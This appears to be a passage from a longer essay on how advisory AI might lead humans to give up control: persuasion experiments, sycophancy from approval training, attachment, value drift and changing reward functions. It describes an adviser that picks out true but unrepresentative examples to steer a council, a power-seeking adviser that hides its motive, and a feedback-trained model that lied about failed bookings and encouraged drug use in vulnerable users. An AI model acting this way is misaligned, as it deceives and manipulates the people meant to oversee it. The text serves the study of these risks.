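After ten years of weekly briefings, the adviser would know that one member trusts statistics and another changes her mind only after a long argument. This knowledge may help it less than people fear. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave AI models information about the people they were trying to persuade, including their existing views and sometimes their age, gender and politics. On average, this moved people's opinions by only another 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to a person's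 psychological profile were more persuasive. In none of these experiments had the AI known its listener for anything close to ten years.

The AI adviser's patience probably matters more. A human official who loses an argument eventually drops it, but the AI could answer the fortieth objection as fully as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message on the same subject.

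The adviser would also have a record of being right. If it has proved right in 98 of its last 100 disagreements with the council, a member who disagrees with it has good reason to doubt herself. But those disagreements were about things like harvests and bridge repairs, where everyone could later see who was right. Nobody can check in the same way whether people ought to govern themselves, so the record is much weaker evidence that the adviser is right about that.

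An AI adviser's greatest advantage may be its control over summaries. Suppose a council vetoed 40 of its AI adviser's proposals last year, and half of those vetoes did good. The annual briefing has room for five cases, and the adviser accurately describes five vetoes that did harm. A member who took the five for a random sample would conclude that vetoes usually do harm, because if half the vetoes did good, a random sample of five would contain only harmful ones about once in 42 times.

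A council that reached this conclusion could give up control gradually, without a dramatic vote. It might veto less often, then meet less often, and then stop replacing members who retire. Only the members' beliefs would have changed, not their values, and each step would look like a sensible response to what they had learned.

### Ambitious, sincere and approval-trained advisers

An adviser might pick those five vetoes because it wants authority. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI could want it without valuing it for its own sake. Such an adviser would have a reason to hide its motive, but the council could in principle discover the motive by examining the adviser's internal workings or comparing what it tells different people.

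Another adviser might sincerely believe that people would live better if it made the decisions. If asked, it would say so and give its reasons. It would have no hidden motives to find. It might be right, in which case the council would do well to listen. But it could also be mistaken and still pass every test of honesty. The council would have to judge the adviser's argument on its merits, even though the adviser knows far more about the subject.

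An adviser could also sway the council without having any view about who should govern. If its makers trained it to give answers that people rate highly, it might tell tired members that they could safely leave more to it, and proud members that their vetoes were wise. The training could therefore lead a tired council to give up control and a proud one to keep it for longer, although the proud council would govern badly.

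### What training on approval does

AI companies commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and adjust the chatbot to score well with that model. This makes chatbots more helpful. But people also like agreement and praise, so the training can also teach chatbots to agree with users and praise them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

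In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might happen if companies trained models directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They had a small, safety-trained model talk to simulated users about personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices and politics. They then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated the process.

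Within a few rounds, the model told users that failed bookings had succeeded and encouraged those who wanted to take drugs to do so. In another version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Using a second AI to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed little change.

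Nobody had given the model a goal of manipulating anyone. However, Williams and colleagues had designed the vulnerable users to be gullible, so their experiment shows what this kind of training can produce but doesn't measure how often that happens in practice.

Since then, milder versions of the problem have appeared in real products. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing chatbots for people's well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of updates that made its chatbot too flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-scoring answers. For example, if 30% of a chatbot's answers flatter the user but 50% of its highest-scoring answers do, training it to imitate those answers will make it flatter people more.

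The best evidence from real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude might distort their beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions.

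Users also gave above-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them, and many of these users said they regretted sending them. This suggests that people rate an AI lower for influence they notice and regret, but not for influence they don't notice. Training an AI on such ratings would therefore do little to discourage influence that users don't notice.

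Companies do not have to train on raw ratings, though. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from Claude, the share of answers that took judgement away from the user hardly changed.

More recent evidence suggests that approval training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three small open models through each stage of their training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's agreement with users' opinions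 rose much more, from 82% to 94%, in a later stage that rewards answers a computer can check.

The evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy appears even earlier in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found it in models that had only learned to predict text, but that another researcher could not reproduce this with OpenAI's models.

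These results are consistent with the 2024 experiment, because Yang and colleagues studied ordinary preference data, not training on the ratings of a chatbot's own users. They suggest that a company could stop training on approval and still have an adviser that tells the council what it wants to hear. The adviser could have learned to please people by imitating people who please others.

### What persuasion experiments have found

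In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported an experiment with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant explained their theory to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, which then argued against it over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. This surprised many people because conspiracy beliefs had seemed almost immune to evidence.

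The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were much larger, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to an AI for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The most effective instruction to the AI was to supply a lot of facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models remained.

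The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the factual claims it made were inaccurate. In a newer experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, which suggests that AI can persuade people without relying on inaccurate claims. A council therefore could not protect itself just by checking the adviser's facts.

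Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot about two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of video advertisements in the previous two elections. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points, and that about one in ten participants there changed how they said they would vote. According to Scientific American, about 1,500 people took part in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, and many people still felt persuaded a month later. Nature Asia cautions that the effect in a real campaign is unclear because participants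 knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

### How AI compares with expert human persuaders

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content could be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. By June there was evidence that AI could persuade people better than experts could. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. They paid the human persuaders, gave most of them time to prepare, and offered the best experts prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on British policy questions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

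| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | More research, and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
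| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. Among people who opposed the policy at the start, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

Speed explains much of the difference. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuasion was closely tied to the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not they were accurate. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

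The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give charity an average of 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, compared with 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

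One study found the opposite pattern. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to make their judgements stricter or more lenient. Their judgements shifted in the intended direction, and the shift was larger two weeks later. This would be serious if it held up, but a study this small needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

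### When the persuasion is hidden in everyday use

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an AI for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

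The secret campaign moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much opinions typically vary). A single open conversation about basic income, which other participants had at the end, moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The estimated difference in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 was 1 percentage point for the secret campaign and 21 for the open conversation.

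The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, because it raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the participants in the secret campaign never encountered the subject. But rarity was not the whole explanation, since people whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings to raise the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, and they were no more persuaded. The chatbot's passing remarks were probably too short to have much effect. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

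Other studies also find that people resist an AI more when they suspect its motives. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people are told it is meant to persuade them, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect when people think an AI is politically biased. Simply knowing that an AI wrote a message does not seem to have this effect, according to the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

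This is less reassuring about the council than about companies that might secretly steer millions of users. The council's job is to discuss policy with its adviser, which most people rarely do with a chatbot. Its members would ask for long, detailed arguments, and AI has been most persuasive when it gives them. They would also have little reason to suspect an ulterior motive if the adviser had served them well for decades.

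### Attachment and sympathy

Experiments on political opinion don't measure the feelings people develop for an AI over time. Sharma and colleagues found signs of moderate or severe attachment in 4,150 of the Claude conversations they analyzed. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. Some said only Claude understood them, and some were distressed by limits on how many messages they could send. Most were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had asked it to play.

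Other users treated Claude as an authority, most often as an expert or mentor. A smaller group called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. When Claude passed moral judgement on people in users' lives, the users had nearly always asked for it, and they rarely argued with it.

A chatbot's warmth can also make its claims seem better supported than they are. *Position* describes users with delusions who took ordinary supportive language as evidence that the chatbot agreed with them. A council member would probably not make so extreme a mistake, but after thirty years with a courteous and sympathetic adviser, she might find it hard to tell whether she was persuaded by its argument or just trusted the adviser.

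Sympathy could also affect what the council was willing to do. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which most Americans thought there was some chance that AI models like ChatGPT have conscious experiences. People who think an AI may have feelings might hesitate to shut it down, or think it unfair to deny it a share in decisions. But most Americans in the Blue Rose poll opposed legal rights for AI, so many people seem able to consider that AI might be conscious without drawing political conclusions.

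Such sympathy may be justified. If the adviser could suffer, the council ought to take that into account. But people's sympathy depends on how an AI talks, and its makers can change that without changing whether it feels anything. An adviser trained on approval might express affection because people like hearing it, and the council would have no simple way to tell whether the affection was real.

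There is good evidence that some people become attached to AI, but much less that attachment changes how they vote or govern. The evidence from Claude conversations is observational, and the people who depend on a chatbot most are often lonely or in crisis. Council members might be less vulnerable, at least while they still have families, colleagues and staff.

### How far the results apply to governments

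Nobody has tested whether an AI could persuade a government to give up power. Participants in these experiments risked at most £1 and could forget the conversation afterwards. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that most studies have concerned public policy in Western countries. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Officials would usually know more than the participants did and have more reason to look for flaws in an argument.

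Institutions also have defences that an individual in an online survey lacks. A council can wait six months, ask its staff for a second opinion, and hear from members who disagree, whereas each participant in the experiments heard only one side. These defences work less well if the staff get their information from the same AI adviser, or if that adviser has already answered the dissenting members' objections.

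The effects of repeated persuasion are even less certain. In one of the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. The 2026 follow-up found about 14% remaining after roughly ten months, whereas almost nothing would have been left if opinions had kept reverting at the first month's rate. The two studies used different models and participants, but together they suggest that most of the change fades quickly while a small part lasts. If that part accumulated over many conversations, a weekly briefing could eventually change someone's opinions more than any single conversation could. The field experiment found no clear sign of accumulation over eight weeks, but its chatbot gave each person only a few short arguments.

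*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) surveyed eight researchers on risks of this kind, and they disagreed sharply about which situations were most dangerous.

### How a shared adviser changes the odds

Even if the adviser rarely persuaded any one person, its chance of persuading a council would depend on whether the members decided independently. Suppose a smaller council of nine votes every year on whether to give up its powers, and five votes make a majority. Each member has a 20% chance of being persuaded in time for the vote.

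If the members decide independently, the chance that at least five are persuaded is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of nine. This comes to about 2%. Now suppose all nine rely on one adviser and respond to it in the same way, so that an argument which persuades one persuades them all. The chance of a majority is then 20%, or ten times higher, although no individual member has become easier to persuade.

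A stricter voting rule helps only if the members think independently. Requiring six votes would lower the chance of persuading enough members from 2% to 0.3% if they decided independently, but would leave it at 20% if they all voted the same way. Using more advisers helps more. If three separate advisers each briefed three members, and each group voted together, a majority would require persuading two groups, which has about a 10% chance of happening. The chance would be higher if the three advisers had similar training and tended to find the same arguments convincing.

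A small yearly chance also adds up. If independent members had a fresh 2% chance each year of voting to give up their powers, the chance that they would do so at least once in 50 years would be about 63%. With one shared adviser and a 20% chance each year, it would be 89% after ten years.

These figures assume that each year is independent of the last. Members who resisted an argument last year would probably resist it again, which would lower the long-run risk. But if persuaded members stayed persuaded, the risk would be much higher. With a 20% chance each year of persuading each remaining member, the adviser would be as likely as not to have a majority for giving up power after about three years, even on a council of nine members who thought independently. The council's risk therefore depends as much on how quickly persuasion fades as on how strong it is at first.

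## How human values could shift through long reliance on AI

Value drift would probably take generations, whereas an adviser that set out to persuade the council might succeed within a few years. Drift could also happen without anyone arguing for the result or wanting it. The council's founders cared a great deal about people governing themselves. Their great-grandchildren might know all the founders' reasons and find nothing wrong with them, but care little about them.

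Long reliance on AI could shift human values in at least four ways. AI systems would choose which questions and options people saw. New systems would learn from people who had learned from older systems. People would lose practice in judging for themselves. Each generation would treat the previous generation's reliance as normal.

### Which questions and options people see

Suppose a town has money for one project, and its officials ask an AI for options. The AI suggests a library, a bridge, a clinic, a park and a bus route, but not a public vote on how to spend the money. Nobody has argued against a vote, but the officials pick one of the five sensible projects on the list. After thirty years of such lists, the town would hold fewer votes, and its officials might no longer see a vote as the natural way to decide.

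*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how writers with an AI assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluate and build on what the assistant shows them. They can reject every suggestion, but they may never think of the ideas they would have had on their own.

An older experiment suggests that AI writing help can change opinions as well as texts. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side. Both the posts and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted considerably towards that side. Jakesch and colleagues call this latent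 persuasion, and note that a model might favour an opinion by accident, without its makers knowing.

GPT-3 is now a very old model, and in early trials it began to agree with people who argued firmly for the other side. To keep it on its original side, the researchers inserted a hidden reminder just before each writer's latest sentence. Without such reminders, an assistant may adopt its user's views more than it influences them. It would then be less likely to push everyone in the same direction, but also less likely to show people a view they don't already hold.

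### Models that learn from people who learned from models

AI companies train new models partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. If people took some of their views from an earlier model, those views will be more common in the new model's training data, and the new model will probably repeat them more often. Users who treat the new model as an independent source are then counting the same evidence twice, because its answers partly reflect their own views.

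Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe this loop mathematically. In their model, a group of N consists of one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result back to them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if

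(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1

and that it almost surely never does if the left-hand side is greater than 1. Above that threshold, double-counted evidence piles up faster than new observations come in. Accidents in the earliest observations then decide what everyone ends up believing, and they believe it with growing confidence.

If the two weights are equal, the council of twelve and its adviser would cross the threshold once each gave the other's confidence a weight of more than about 29%. For a council of a hundred, the weight would only need to exceed 10%.

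The proof doesn't require any member of the group to be an AI. Villagers who repeat each other's gossip and forget where they heard it can meet the same kind of condition, yet they do change their minds, partly because people sometimes notice a loop and discount it, and some of them check facts. The model leaves out both of these, and it also leaves out that AI systems learn from sources other than human opinion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent AI abilities would work against lock-in, but leave open whether they would be strong enough to prevent it. Their result also concerns questions with a true answer. The question of whether people should govern themselves may not have one, in which case no amount of observation would reverse a shift in people's views.

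They also ran a simulation in which an AI model played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an apparent expert that was getting its views from them. On every topic, their opinions ended up bunched near one end of the scale. Real people's opinions may be much harder to change.

Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' own messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the idea of a feedback loop. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after such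 switches, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a laboratory experiment on how a biased AI affects people's judgements. Participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw the answers of an AI biased towards "sad". Among 50 people who thought the AI was another person, the share of "sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first round of interaction to 55.3% in the last. Judging faces is very different from holding a political value, but these people picked up the bias without hearing any argument for it.

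### Losing practice in judging

People find out what they value partly by making choices and living with them. A mother who visits four schools and argues with her husband about them learns that she cares more about kind teachers than exam results. If an AI chose for her, it might pick the same school, but she would know less about what she wanted. A society that let AI make most of its hard choices could likewise end up with good schools and courts but only a vague idea of what it wanted them for.

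Losing a skill does not always take power away from people. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, but who still get where they want to go. In their view, it does so only if people needed the skill to see their situation accurately, work out what they value or act on those values.

Their analysis of Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 shows where people rely on AI for such judgements. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs or taking over their judgements or decisions, compared with about 5% on society and culture and less than 1% on software development.

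The study found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs (0.048% of conversations) or taken actions that didn't fit their own values (0.018%). It found no case of a user visibly adopting a value judgement that wasn't their own. This is only mildly reassuring, because the method could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. People whose values have drifted usually think their new values are right, so they would see no problem to mention.

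Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of these conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, especially after May 2025. This may be because people came to trust AI more or because different people began to submit ratings, but the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### What each generation takes as normal

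In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly pointed out that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level. So stocks could shrink for a century without any generation seeing the whole decline.

Reliance on AI could grow gradually over generations. The first generation would remember making decisions alone and would ask an AI only about the hard ones. Their children would learn at school to check with it first. Their grandchildren might think it reckless to decide anything important without it, as people now think it reckless to drive without a seat belt. Suppose each generation makes 90% as many decisions for itself as its parents did. No generation would notice a large change, but after twenty generations, or about 500 years, people would make only 12% as many decisions for themselves as the first generation did.

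Support for human control could fade without any debate as people lose the habit of exercising it. Many parish council seats in England already go uncontested, although hardly anyone campaigns against parish councils. If fewer people stood for the council of twelve, it would probably govern worse, which would give people another reason to leave decisions to the adviser. Newspapers would stop covering its meetings, and a child could grow up without meeting anyone who wanted to serve on it.

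People who noticed their society's values shifting would find it hard to stop. Few would try hard, because one person can't change a whole society's values. Each step would look harmless, and some would look like moral progress, which they might be. Governments could try to preserve the old values through schools, but values also change through private conversation and reflection, which a free society can't police.

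### When AI mediates public deliberation

AI could also help people govern themselves better, which might make them more attached to self-government. In AI-mediated deliberation, people work out what to think or decide using information, options, arguments or summaries from AI systems. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024.

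Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system drafts several statements that the group might agree on, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to choose one from these predicted rankings. Members criticise the chosen statement, and the system revises it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges rated the AI's statements as clearer and fairer. Groups were less divided afterwards, but people who exchanged views without a mediator did not converge. Support for the majority's position grew, though the revised statements also included the minority's criticisms. On controversial questions, different groups tended to move in the same direction. The researchers concluded that bias in the AI did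 not explain this.

These are good results for democracy, and a council that wanted to keep the public involved could use such a system. Its long-term effects are harder to predict, and the experiments were too short to test them. The system chooses between drafts by predicting which one members will approve of, and members never see the drafts it rejects. If every town used the same mediator, a slight bias in its drafts would affect the whole country. People who always had a mediator might also get worse at finding a compromise without one.

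### What happens over weeks and months

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues found no sign that AI influence builds up with repeated exposure. The group with the secretly persuasive chatbot did not differ detectably from the others in its views on basic income in any of the seven weekly surveys. In the final survey, the estimated effect was larger among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the previous 24 hours (0.099 standard deviations) than among those whose conversations had done so in the previous week (0.059). People were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the pattern suggests that the effect of the chatbot's passing remarks fades within days.

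A longer discussion had a more lasting effect. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to be positive about social media with some participants and balanced with the rest. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of that shift remained three weeks later.

Other recent studies differ on how long the effects of one conversation last. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that a single chat changed how partisans saw each other, but the effects had faded by a follow-up more than two weeks later. The small study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* found a lasting shift in moral judgements, but overall the shift did not extend to how severely people wanted to punish the acts they judged.

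The people in all these studies went home to families, friends and news sources that had not changed, which probably helped their views return toward what they had been. In a society where most schooling, news and friendship came through AI, people's surroundings would change along with their views. No study has lasted long enough to show what would happen then.

### Whose wants an AI should serve

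*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why "give people what they want" is an incomplete instruction for an AI that is meant to avoid causing drift. Developers usually train an AI to maximise the sum of rewards R(s, a, s′), where s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action and s′ is the state that follows. The reward stands for how much a person likes the result, and this method assumes that what the person likes stays the same.

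Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. Its aim over H steps is then to maximise

U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1

but this means nothing until someone says which θ to use. It could be the person's state of mind at the start, at each step or at the end.

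In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he values a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who values a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the AI stops showing them, he goes back to his original values. The table gives totals over ten days, starting with Bob as a non-believer.

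| What the AI does | Total by Bob's wants at the start | Total by his wants on each day | Total by his wants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories daily | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

Bob is easier to please once he believes in conspiracies, so an AI that serves the wants he ends up with will convert him. An AI that serves the wants he has each day will convert him too, because one bad day is followed by nine very good ones. Neither AI needs to dislike the old Bob or have any interest in conspiracies.

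An AI that serves Bob's original wants protects him here, but it would do the opposite if he had started out believing conspiracy theories. It would keep feeding them to him and draw him back in if he lost interest. Serving original wants can also make people miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and the AI would push him into poetry and keep him there.

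Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can treat the two cases differently, because they are mathematically identical.

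They compare eight answers to the question of whose wants should count.

| Whose wants count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The AI gains from any influence the person later approves of |
| The person's at the start | Old wants become fixed, or the person ends up miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve their wants, and may still influence them badly |
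| The person's at each moment, but the AI must not change how they develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's right now, with no thought for later | The AI is less capable and may still use quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Those of one version of the person, chosen in advance | Someone has to choose the version, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Those of every version the person could become, none of which may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |

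Each answer can either reward influence that people would object to or make the AI too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises may be possible, since people help friends whose wants change, even without a theory of how to do it.

They suggest that the same formalism could describe a whole society. The founders of the council want people to govern, but their great-grandchildren may not want that. If the adviser serves the founders, it overrules the living. If it serves whoever is alive, it has an incentive to bring about a generation that is easy to satisfy. People who don't want to govern may well be easier to satisfy, since the adviser need not wait for their votes or allow for their mistakes. The adviser could instead serve the wants that living people would have had without AI, but after four generations nobody could know what those were.

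Long-term planning can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues study a simple case in which people's wants can change from one set to another but not back. They prove that an AI that serves people's wants at each moment and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to change those wants if people would be better satisfied on average under the second set than they ever could be under the first. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but encourages others. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks but later loses viewers' trust. An AI adviser that planned over centuries would have little reason to use clickbait, but it would have plenty of time to benefit from changing what people want.

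### How long drift could take

Suppose 20% of people support a handover, and one takes place as soon as support reaches 50%. Suppose also that support moves at random, typically by about one percentage point a year, with no overall trend. Random moves partly cancel out, so after t years support will typically have moved by about √t points, or only 10 points after a century.

Support has to reach 50% only once, however, even if it would have fallen back the next year. For every random path that reaches 50% and ends higher, an equally likely path reaches it and ends lower. The chance of a handover within t years is therefore twice the chance that support ends above 50%:

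P = 2 × [1 − Φ(30/(σ√t))]

Here σ is the typical yearly movement in points, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. P reaches one half when 30/(σ√t) is about 0.674. The median wait is therefore about 2,000 years for σ = 1 and a ninth of that, about 220 years, for σ = 3.

Even a small steady push matters. If support also rises by 0.1 points a year, the average wait for a 30-point rise is 30/0.1 = 300 years.

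| How support moves | Handover within 100 years | Handover within 1,000 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 1 point a year | 0.3% | 34% | 2,000 years |
| At random, 3 points a year | 32% | 75% | 220 years |
| At random, 1 point a year, plus a push of 0.1 | 4% | 99% | 260 years |

A typical poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a shift in values of 0.1 points a year would take around two decades to exceed it. Each of the mechanisms above could shift values at that rate without anyone noticing for a generation.

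The calculation behind these figures allows support to fall below zero, which is impossible. Some paths go far below zero and take an extremely long time to come back. If support instead bounced back whenever it reached zero, the median wait in the first row would fall to about 1,500 years.

A pull back towards the starting value has a much larger effect in the other direction. People might have a lasting attachment to self-government that draws support for a handover back towards 20%. If the pull closes 1% of the gap each year, and support also moves randomly by one point a year, it will usually stay within about 7 points of 20%. The average wait for a handover then rises to roughly half a million years, so human control would be close to permanent as long as the pull lasted.

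But the pull might weaken, or the level that support returns to might change. That level will move if each generation takes the support it grew up with as normal. If the level rises by 0.1 points a year, support will follow about 10 points behind and will more likely than not reach 50% within 400 years. So how long human control lasts may depend less on how much opinion fluctuates than on whether anything keeps pulling it back to the same level.

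Real public opinion can move much faster than this. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021, or more than 1.7 points a year. That change came with decades of open argument, in which opponents could reply. Slow drift gives people more time to respond, but they are less likely to notice that they should.

### Whether values have always changed this way

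Values have changed throughout history, usually without anyone planning it, which raises the question of why AI should make this a special danger. The largest changes seem to have followed economic and technical ones. Farming, for example, spread without foragers first coming to prefer hierarchy, hard labour and living close to their animals, and values that suited it spread too. A forager might have found the result appalling, but few people today want to go back. Human nature also sets limits, since people everywhere care about their children, friends and standing among others. Without new technology, human values might never drift very far.

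This is a good objection to the purely random version of the threshold example. If values mostly follow the economy, they don't change at random, and 2,000 years is not a serious estimate of the wait. But a steady push in one direction then becomes more likely. If AI left companies and governments with less need of people, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, the new economy might favor contentment and a willingness to leave things alone. Support for human control would then fall because the economy had changed, much as foragers' values gave way to farmers'.

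After earlier changes in values, people were also free to change their values again and act on the new ones, but they might not be able to do so after a permanent handover.

History also offers some hope to people who want human control to last, because some values have long withstood economic pressure. Vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have broadly similar climates and crops. Most of Europe has been Christian, and most of the Middle East Muslim, for about a thousand years, despite enormous changes in how people live. An attachment to self-government could last as long. But parents, priests and teachers who held those older values passed them on to each generation. If AI systems did most of the teaching, the survival of that attachment would depend heavily on what the systems' developers had trained them to teach.

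## Telling a sound change of mind from a manipulated one

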